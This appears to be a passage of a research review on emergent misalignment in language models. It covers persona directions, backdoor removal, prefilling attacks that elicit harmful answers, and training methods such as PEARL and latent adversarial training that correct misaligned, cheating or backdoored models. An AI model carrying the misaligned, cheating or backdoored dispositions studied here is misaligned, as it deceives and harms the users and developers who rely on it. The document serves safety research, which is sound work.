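Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's activity came from it. Nadaf did this in four unrelated fields, including code, and found that the fields shared a small set of directions.

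Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice and removed these directions from its activity at every step. None of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% when nothing was removed and 27.5% when the same number of random directions was removed. Adding the directions to the original model in increasing amounts raised misalignment from zero to 45.4%, a higher rate than the bad training itself produced.

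The block also had a serious side effect, as the model learned almost none of the bad advice. Its score on that narrow behaviour fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf accepts that the block may have removed the ability to play any bad character. If so, the experiment shows that broad misalignment cannot form without these directions, but not that anyone can remove misalignment without removing other abilities too.

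Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, blocked a persona direction while training a larger Qwen model on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often as a control with a random direction blocked. The insecure coding probably survived because a model can write flawed code without playing a reckless character, whereas giving reckless advice is part of playing one.

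### Steering away from the persona

Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result when they subtracted the persona direction during training on bad medical advice. The models became more misaligned. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
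| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The highest single run with the smaller model reached 51.2%. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad data requires an activity of 1 along the persona direction. If the experimenters subtract 1 throughout training, the model must produce 2 to fit the data, and it still produces 2 once they stop. If they add 1 instead, the model has nothing to learn and stays at 0. Removing the direction fixes the activity at 0 whatever the model produces, so strengthening the persona direction would not help the model fit the data.

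The same arithmetic suggests that adding the persona during corrective training would make the correction stronger. If the experimenters add 1, the model would have to produce −1 to reach a total of 0, and it would keep producing −1 after training. The stronger correction could still be an overlay, with a new negative contribution cancelling an old positive one.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that whether removing a persona direction helps depends on the data. They think it works for insecure code, where the persona is a shortcut, and can backfire for openly harmful advice, where the persona is part of a more complicated solution. But they removed the direction in the code experiment and subtracted it in the medical one, so the difference in results may come from the method. Nadaf's result suggests this too, since removing the directions during training on bad advice eliminated misalignment.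 The studies also differ in model size and in the number of weights trained, so comparing them is not conclusive.

### When training finds another route

A softer block can preserve the narrow behaviour but may not last. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B after checking that each could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then trained the original model on bad data, penalising any of these features that moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad data, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only about 4%.

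With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned. To find where it was coming from, the researchers restored the original model's activity at the penalised layer as the model wrote its answers. The misalignment disappeared, so it must still have been passing through that layer. A new search found other features there that could produce it, and penalising both sets of features kept misalignment lower.

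Corrective training would not create the same pressure to misbehave through other features, because its data no longer rewards misbehaviour. A relearning test would bring that pressure back. An experimenter who monitored only the original features could then miss misbehaviour that returned through others, so the test has to measure the model's answers too.

### Removing the persona after training

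The persona directions matter less once a model has become misaligned. When Nadaf removed them while a misaligned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36%, with a wide margin of error (17% to 52%). Removing random directions had almost no effect. The remaining misalignment may depend on other mechanisms, or removing directions while the model is answering may be a weaker intervention.

Drake and Eberstadt found a somewhat larger effect in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its persona direction from one group of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing it from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

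The direction also has to be the right one for the model. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not repair the medical model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but removing one taken from an insecure-code model increased it. Nadaf, by contrast, found that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had shifted in very similar directions. Perhaps kinds of bad advice resemble one another more than they resemble bad code. Either way, a corrected model could look normal along one misalignment direction and still be abnormal along the one that affects its behavior.

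### The dose test

All the interventions so far either act during bad training or have to stay in place while the model is running. Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition permanently by editing weights, in three ways:

- The first edit tried to separate a general tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a villain, and to remove only the tendency. It reduced the ability at least as much.
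- The second deleted the persona's share of the weight changes that bad training had made. That share was only 0.3% of the total, and deleting it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment.
- The third stopped six weight matrices from writing along the persona directions.

Nadaf used the third edit to test whether an intervention has removed a disposition or only suppressed it. The test involves adding the persona direction to the edited model in increasing doses and recording the dose needed to bring out misbehaviour. If the edit removed the disposition, the edited model should need a higher dose than the unedited model, or respond less to each increase. If the edit only suppressed it, the dose that works on the unedited model should still work.

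For each of 75 questions, the test compared the probabilities of a prepared misaligned answer and a prepared aligned one, rather than counting misaligned answers. The score was the logarithm of the misaligned answer's probability minus the logarithm of the aligned answer's. The threshold was an average rise of 4 points above the model's own starting score, which multiplies the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the aligned answer's by about 55.

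| Model | Direction added | Rise in score per unit of dose | Lowest dose that passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, measured again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | None |

The edited model passed the threshold at the same dose as the unedited one. The doses went up in steps of 0.075, so the test could have missed a small difference, but the edited model also responded about 21% more strongly to each increase. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

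There was little reason for the required dose to change. The edit prevented a few matrices from producing activity along the persona directions, but the test supplied that activity directly, and the later layers that respond to it were unedited. When Nadaf searched for the persona again in the edited model, about 97% of the new direction lay within the directions that the edit was supposed to have cleared. This is better evidence that the edit failed, since other weights were evidently still producing activity along those directions.

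The edited model was also a copy of the original Qwen, which had never had any bad training, so there was no learned disposition for the test to bring back. The test showed that the edit left the model as easy to push into misbehaviour as before.

Nadaf also reports a check that used a prompt similar to those in inoculation prompting, without adding a persona direction. Nadaf writes in the main text that the edited model's score then passed the threshold, but in the appendix that it rose without passing. Because these accounts conflict, it is safer not to rely on this check.

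The study is also limited to one author's work on one model with 14 billion parameters. All three edits used the same method to translate directions in the model's activity into directions in its weights, and the result barely overlapped with the misalignment direction. Bad training concentrates its changes in a different set of weight directions. Nadaf never tried editing those after training, so another edit might succeed. None of the edits was corrective training either, so their failure doesn't show that corrective training would fail.

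### Applying the test to corrective training

Nadaf's standard for removal would be too strict for a corrected model. The original Qwen passed the threshold at a dose of 0.15 without any bad training, so even a correction that restored the original weights would fail. A fairer test would be whether the corrected model is easier to push into misbehaviour than the original.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) used this kind of comparison in a relearning test. The experimenters took a model with a backdoor and removed the direction responsible for it from the weights that earlier training had added. The trigger stopped working completely, but after one pass through five bad examples it worked every time. The same five examples had no effect on the original model or on one trained only on harmless data, so the edit had clearly left something behind.

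A dose test of corrective training would compare the original model, the misaligned model and the corrected one. The experimenter would add the misaligned model's persona direction to each in increasing doses and count the misaligned answers. Nadaf's score would be unsuitable because it measures the rise from each model's own starting point, which would hide a higher starting point in the corrected model. If the corrected model misbehaved at a lower dose than the original, the correction would have left part of the disposition in place. Needing the same dose would be evidence for rewriting, although the disposition could still survive along other directions.

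There is already a hint of such a head start. Wang and colleagues measured persona features in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and then given corrective training. When the corrective data was good health advice, the "toxic persona" feature became less active but did not return to its original level. The remaining activity could be part of the old disposition or a harmless side effect of training on health advice. Giving the original GPT-4o the same health training and measuring the feature would help to tell which.

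## Training experiments that activate the behaviour before correcting it

Ordinary corrective training makes a model misbehave less often, which leaves fewer chances to correct whatever produced the misbehaviour. Several research groups have tried to solve this problem by deliberately eliciting the bad behaviour and correcting it as it happens. None of them set out to test reconsolidation, but their experiments come closest to showing whether activating the behaviour makes a correction last longer.

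### How PEARL works

He and colleagues tested such a method on their two model organisms, one that cheats by following planted hints and one that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They call it Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or PEARL. It has five steps:

1. The misaligned model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers store only the bad answers. For the cheating model, these are the answers that pick the option in the hint. For the insecure-code model, they are answers that a second language model scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment, which leaves about six per question.
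2. The researchers may give the model a short round of supervised training on good answers, called a warm-up.
3. For each question, the model begins new answers from three places. One is the bare question, and the other two are random points partway through a stored bad answer.
4. The model writes four or eight continuations from each starting point, and a grader scores only the new text.
5. Training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely. It skips the stored opening, so the model never practises writing the bad text.

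Training weights each continuation by how it compares with the others from the same starting point:

weight = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model writes four continuations of a half-written cheating answer and recovers in only one, for scores of +1, −1, −1 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery gets a weight of 1.7 and each of the others gets −0.6. If all four had the same score, PEARL would discard the group because there would be nothing to compare.

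Ordinary reinforcement learning runs into that problem as the model improves. Once nearly every answer to a bare question is good, the scores hardly differ and training almost stops changing the model. A bad opening makes failure likely again. Under the learning rule described earlier, it keeps the misaligned feature active and the error above zero.

### Which corrections survived retraining

He and colleagues then retrained the corrected models on the original bad data. The first table covers the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, after correction without a warm-up. The cheating rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint but changed to the wrong option when a hint pointed to it.

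| Corrective method | Cheating rate after correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Supervised training from bad openings | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

For comparison, the rate was 26.1% in the original model, before anyone taught it to cheat, and 70.3% in the misaligned one.

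Part of PEARL's lead comes from its cheating rate being 4 to 6 points lower before the retraining began. The PEARL model also relearned more slowly, as its rate rose by 20 points over the 2,000 examples, compared with 27 to 30 for the other methods. Its rate rose the most over the first 500 examples, but the differences at that stage are within the noise. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples roughly doubled the cheating rate after each of PEARL, supervised training and ordinary reinforcement learning.

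The second table covers the broadly misaligned GPT-OSS-20B. The corrective data for this model consisted of 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers, and both reinforcement learning methods began with a warm-up.

| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no correction | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised training | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
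| Supervised training from bad openings | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The first row shows the original model, which had not previously been trained on insecure code. Many relearning tests lack this comparison. Every corrected model in the table became misaligned more slowly than the original, even the one corrected with plain supervised training. These figures therefore show none of the unusually fast relearning that would reveal a surviving disposition. The results are less clear for the first few hundred examples. After 500 examples, one alternative grader found 13.9% of the supervised model's answers misaligned, compared with 5.6% for the original model, though two others did not find this pattern.

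Slow relearning doesn't prove that the correction rewrote the disposition either. After retrieval-extinction, Monfils's rats relearned a fear more slowly than untrained rats learned it, which suggested that they had kept some protective learning. The 500 safe answers might likewise protect any model, whatever it had learned before. To test this, He and colleagues would have to give the original model the same correction before training it on insecure code.

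Comparing PEARL with the 6.28% for ordinary reinforcement learning also probably overstates PEARL's advantage. Ordinary reinforcement learning held up better without the warm-up, ending at 3.22%. PEARL also had three times as many answers to learn from, because it started from three places. When He and colleagues dropped the warm-up and gave ordinary reinforcement learning as many answers per question as PEARL (24), 1.50% of its answers were misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. In a test of 800 answers, that is about 12 bad answers compared with one. Bad openings may still have helped, but most of the gain over supervised training came from reinforcement learning itself.

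The cheating results have the same weakness. PEARL used up to three times as many answers per question to reach 21.8% as ordinary reinforcement learning used to reach 36.3%. When ordinary reinforcement learning used eight answers per question instead of four, it ended at a figure He and colleagues give only as over 20%. The extra answers might therefore explain much of the gap.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the insecure-code experiments and also graded the final test, so the model might only have learned to score well with that grader. This seems unlikely. When three other graders were used, PEARL's misalignment rate was 0.5% or less after 18,000 examples. On 48 questions not used in training, the misalignment rate was 2.0% for PEARL, 5.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 10.4% for supervised training.

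PEARL was not always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, PEARL and supervised training both held cheating to about 7.5% after 500 examples, but supervised training was more durable after 2,000. He et al. think this is because supervised examples can target the hints directly. That can't be the whole explanation, since supervised training had the same advantage on GPT-OSS-20B but was less durable than PEARL there.

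### Bad openings without reinforcement learning

The comparison between the two supervised methods is the most informative one for the reconsolidation hypothesis. In the second method, He and colleagues took the openings of stored bad answers and added a sentence that changes course, followed by the same good answer used in plain supervised training. The model learned only from the added text. If correcting a behaviour while it is under way were enough, this model should have resisted retraining better than the one given plain supervised training. In the cheating experiment, it ended at 35.4%, compared with 35.5% for plain supervised training.

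Reinforcement learning without bad openings did no better, at 36.3%, so only the combination of the two helped. In the insecure-code experiment, supervised training from bad openings had a small advantage over plain supervised training at every stage, but after 18,000 examples the difference was within the variation between runs. On the 48 separate questions, plain supervised training did better, at 10.4% compared with 12.5% for bad openings.

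This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but it is not a clean test, for several reasons:

- The cheating model saw a planted hint before every corrective example in both conditions. The hint is what triggers the cheating, so the tendency was probably active in both. The comparison shows that a half-written bad answer added little to the trigger, not that activation is useless.
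- Many of the bad openings probably contained no cheating. He and colleagues had taught the model to notice the hint somewhere in the middle of its reasoning, and they cut the stored answers at random points. Perhaps half of the cuts came before the cheating began.
- Every correction after a bad opening started with the same words, "On reflection, I should not continue down that path." As in the two-weight example, the model could have tied part of the correction to this sentence. Retraining that made the sentence less likely would then have removed the good answer along with it.
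- There were only three training runs per method. Given how much the runs varied, the cheating experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several points. It would probably have detected one as large as the 14 points that separated PEARL from supervised training.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with the fixed sentence because the model generates its own recoveries from a bad opening, and these are likely to vary. It also directly lowers the probability of the bad continuations, whereas supervised training mainly raises the probability of one good text. Either difference could explain why bad openings helped only in combination with reinforcement learning. The experiments by He and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

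### Practice at recovering

He and colleagues attribute PEARL's durability to the range of situations it covers. They draw on a result from imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. A car trained only on recordings of good driving would have no examples of how to recover after drifting towards the verge, so a small mistake could become a large one. The remedy is to train the system in the situations its own mistakes create.

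A corrected model has a similar gap because ordinary training teaches it to begin well but gives it little practice at recovering from a bad beginning. Retraining on bad data makes bad beginnings more likely. A model without that practice continues in the same way, while a model trained with PEARL tends to recover.

This explanation doesn't require a period in which the old behaviour becomes changeable. The opening matters only because it determines what the model practises. The explanation also implies that training should protect only against failures similar to those it included. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since the stored answers in each of their experiments came from a single misaligned model.

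However, supervised training from bad openings covered the same situations and gained little, so coverage cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the explanation may be that the model made its own attempts to recover and was penalised when they failed.

### Recovery examples

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presents the supervised version of the idea. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If training cuts the chance of a harmful first word to 1% but leaves a 90% chance of continuing harmfully after it, the model gives a harmful answer only 0.9% of the time. Anyone who supplies that first word, however, gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

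"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes training Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The aim was for safety training to affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. The training data contained 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Half the time the refusal came straight away, and half the time it followed up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before this training.

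The model also gave fewer harmful answers than the original Llama model after retraining. After repeated training on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original. After training on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rates were 2.1% and 23.4%.

But the comparison is unequal because the original model had no extra safety training. The 256 refusals might have helped just as much without the harmful openings. The null result from He and colleagues matters because they modelled their supervised method on these examples and did compare it with ordinary corrections.

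*AdvChain* (2025) extends recovery examples to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In some of its examples, the reasoning drifts towards a harmful answer and then turns back. In others, it starts out too cautious and then becomes helpful.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, combined bad openings with reinforcement learning, as PEARL does. They first showed how strongly the opening of a model's reasoning affects what follows. A 32-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 72 to 35 when it had to continue from 200 words of reasoning written by a much less safe model. Their method, RECAP, supplies an unsafe start to the reasoning for some harmful requests, and the model gets a high reward only if it recovers. As in PEARL, the model is trained only on the text it adds.

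RECAP raised an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on a set of disguised harmful requests to 88.8, compared with 72.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The test supplied no bad reasoning, so the benefit carried over to ordinary use.

Peng and colleagues also varied the openings while keeping the requests the same. Openings with unsafe reasoning helped, but openings with safe reasoning made the result worse than having no opening at all. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it has little to learn. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than that correction works better when the behaviour is active, as the hypothesis requires.

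Using bad openings for every harmful request worked less well than using them for only some. Peng and colleagues think the model came to rely on the openings as a cue for safe reasoning and never learned to begin it by itself. The supervised training from bad openings by He and colleagues appears to have included no examples without them, which may be another reason it gained so little.

The bad reasoning in RECAP came from other models. Reasoning from a small Llama model worked about as well on a Qwen model as reasoning from another Qwen model. Training therefore doesn't need to replay the model's own bad answers, which fits better with the model practising recovery than with it reopening a particular stored memory. The borrowed text may still activate the model's own unsafe tendencies. Peng and colleagues mainly tested attacks on the finished model, which provides little evidence about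 whether the benefit survives retraining.

### Activating the behaviour inside the model

Instead of writing a bad opening, an experimenter can change the model's internal activity. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, repeat two steps. In the first, they leave the weights alone and search for a small change δ to the model's activity h that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely:

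h becomes h + δ, with a limit on the size of δ

The second step keeps that change in place and trains the weights to produce a good answer despite it. This resembles the steering experiments described earlier, but here the search finds a new δ for each example, and training corrects the model while δ is present.

The method can bring out a behaviour even when nobody knows what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues used it on five models with backdoors, without training on the triggers. In one model, a safety score for answers to prompts with the trigger rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 after the same training with internal disturbances. Answers to prompts without the trigger scored about equally well after either version.

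They also tested whether models could relearn knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking after being trained to lose it. Retraining each model up to 20 times on the same two examples closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score when ordinary methods had been used to remove the knowledge, but only 59.9% when the removal methods included internal disturbances.

The percentages make the benefit look larger than it is, because the models trained with disturbances began relearning with lower scores and had a wider gap to close. On biology questions, relearning after one method raised accuracy by 26 points without disturbances and by 29 points with them. On hacking questions, relearning after another method raised accuracy by 7 points in both cases. In these comparisons, the disturbances made the initial removal more thorough but did not slow the relearning. Sheshadri and colleagues say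 they have not confirmed that the method removes the circuitry behind the behaviour.

Easley and Farquhar (*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, 2026) extend this approach by training how a model represents a harmful instruction, not only how it responds. They had noticed that correcting responses leaves close substitutes for the corrected behaviour. After training with one such method, a model whose backdoor made it express hatred sometimes expressed the same hatred in garbled words.

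Their method trains different layers in turn. The middle layers learn to make the representation of a harmful instruction resemble that of a harmless one. Then the early layers learn to produce new representations that still lead to harmful output, and the middle layers learn to neutralise those too. To remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger, Easley and Farquhar first plant a second backdoor with a similar effect and a known trigger, then correct the planted one. After this, a model with an insecure-code backdoor wrote code as secure as a model without one.

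The result shows that activating a related behaviour can be enough to correct a hidden one. But it comes from presenting the trigger, not from retraining the model, so it can't show whether the stored behaviour changed or was covered by a very general overlay.

### Activating a trait while bad examples teach it

Inoculation prompting also activates an unwanted trait during training, but the training answers show the trait instead of correcting it. Developers use this method so that the model learns something else from those answers, such as how to write code, without picking up the trait.

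Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain how this works. If the prompt asks the model to cheat and the model already cheats when asked, a training example that shows cheating teaches it little, because the output already matches the target and there is almost no error to learn from.

PEARL keeps the model's output bad while training it towards good answers, which produces a large error. Activating a trait therefore reduces learning when the training answers show the same trait, and increases it when they contradict the trait.

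As this explanation predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually protected better if they brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The relationship was noisy, and more passes through the data sometimes weakened the protection. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues studied in 2025, applies the same principle to a model's internal activity. Experimenters add the direction for a trait to that activity while the model trains on bad examples, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce the trait.

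Recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), falls between prevention and correction. As Africa and Holmes (2026) describe it in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the model writes answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers under an instruction that permits it. The permissive instruction may activate the bad tendency, while the training answers tend to be good. Azarbal and colleagues used the method mainly to stop a model from learning to exploit its grader. The experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* that put an instruction to stop at nothing before highly aligned answers had a similar structure, but it aimed to repair an existing fault.

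| Method | What is active during training | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | The opening of a harmful answer | A prepared refusal |
| PEARL | The opening of the misaligned model's own bad answer | The model's own good continuations |
| RECAP | Another model's unsafe reasoning | The model's own safe answers |
| Latent adversarial training | Internal activity that favours a harmful answer | A good answer |
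| Easley and Farquhar's method | The representation of a harmful instruction | The response to a similar harmless instruction |
| Recontextualization | An instruction that permits misbehaviour | Answers written under an instruction that discourages it |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that asks for the trait | The bad answers |
| Preventative steering | The internal direction for the trait | The bad answers |

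Later work on inoculation suggests that the trait often remains, tied to the instruction. Cue tests had already pointed to this, and Africa and Holmes examined it by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. They trained models on reckless advice about extreme sports with the token present, then deleted the token before testing. When given the English instruction, a Qwen model produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after theirs.

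Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait rather than removing it. They used a Gemma model's weights to search automatically for prompts that would bring back the reckless advice, and it returned almost as fully as after inoculation in English. They contrast their method with gradient routing, which sends the updates from flagged bad examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights.

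Part of inoculation's apparent benefit may not depend on activating the trait. Africa and Holmes cite work by Riché and Warncke, who attribute some of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. The model learns to behave badly when the prompt is present and is then tested without it. An experiment on activation therefore needs a control with equally distinctive but irrelevant text in the same place.

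He et al. included inoculation in their relearning test. They trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, then retrained it on the same code without the instruction. Misalignment rose from 3.43% to 16.23% after 18,000 examples, which is less than the original model's 26.52% but far more than after PEARL.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives two copies of a misaligned model the same corrections, with the behaviour active in only one, and then tries every way of bringing the behaviour back. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods. The main version should use supervised training, because experimenters can then hold the corrective answers fixed.

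| Condition | Text before each correction |
|---|---|
| Active | The opening of the model's own bad answer to the question |
| Inactive | An equally long opening from a harmless answer to a different question |
| Plain | None |

The opening used in the inactive condition has to be irrelevant to the question. If it were the start of a good answer, the correction would just continue it and the model would have less to learn, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment with safe reasoning. With an irrelevant opening, the model has to change course in both conditions, but only the active condition activates the misbehaviour. If the active condition then worked better, the difference would be hard to explain as general practice at changing course.

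To check that the manipulation worked, experimenters should measure activation along the persona direction where each correction begins. They could then exclude any bad openings that did not activate the persona, before looking at the results.

All three conditions should use the same number of training steps and the same amount of corrective text. They may still end with different rates of misbehaviour, so the experimenters could save copies of the model throughout the correction and compare those whose rates match. A second set of runs could use reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of answers in each condition, to test whether activation helps only when the model learns the correction from its own answers.

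The corrections should vary in layout, system prompt and opening words, and some should follow the bare question in every condition. Otherwise, the model could tie the correction to a fixed cue, such as the bad opening. The original model should also go through each kind of corrective training, to show how much protection the corrective data gives a model with no misaligned disposition to change.

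Each corrected model would then undergo all four tests, described at the start, of whether the behaviour can be brought back. As in the two-weight example, the retraining should leave out any cue that appeared only during correction. In He and colleagues' cheating experiment, results for the supervised methods varied by about three percentage points between runs. With that much variation, about seven runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points.

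Even if correction worked better after the behaviour was activated, that would not show that the behaviour becomes changeable for a limited time. To test for that, experimenters need to separate the reminder from the correction in time, as Monfils and colleagues did with their rats. Since a model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next unless its weights change, the reminder would have to be a few training steps on examples of the bad behaviour. Correction would follow immediately or after 10, 100 or 1,000 steps of unrelated training. The rest of the 1,000 unrelated steps would come before the reminder, so that these models all train on the same data. Another group of models would get no reminder.

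The Adam optimiser could produce an effect that looks like a reconsolidation window but isn't one. Adam, which He and colleagues used to update weights, keeps running averages of recent gradients. With their settings, these averages mostly reflect the last 10 to 20 steps, so a reminder could affect a correction that followed soon afterwards, even if the reminder did not make the disposition easier to rewrite. Experimenters should clear the averages before the correction begins.

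Experiments that vary the delay between reminder and correction would also need to account for forgetting. Unrelated training during the delay may weaken the reminder's effect, so the misbehaviour would be stronger before an early correction than before a late one. Researchers could measure the misbehaviour just before each correction and compare models in which it was equally strong. If early correction still lasted longer than late correction in those models, and longer than correction without a reminder, that would be evidence for a window after the reminder when correction is more durable. The ordinary learning rule gives no reason to expect such a window.
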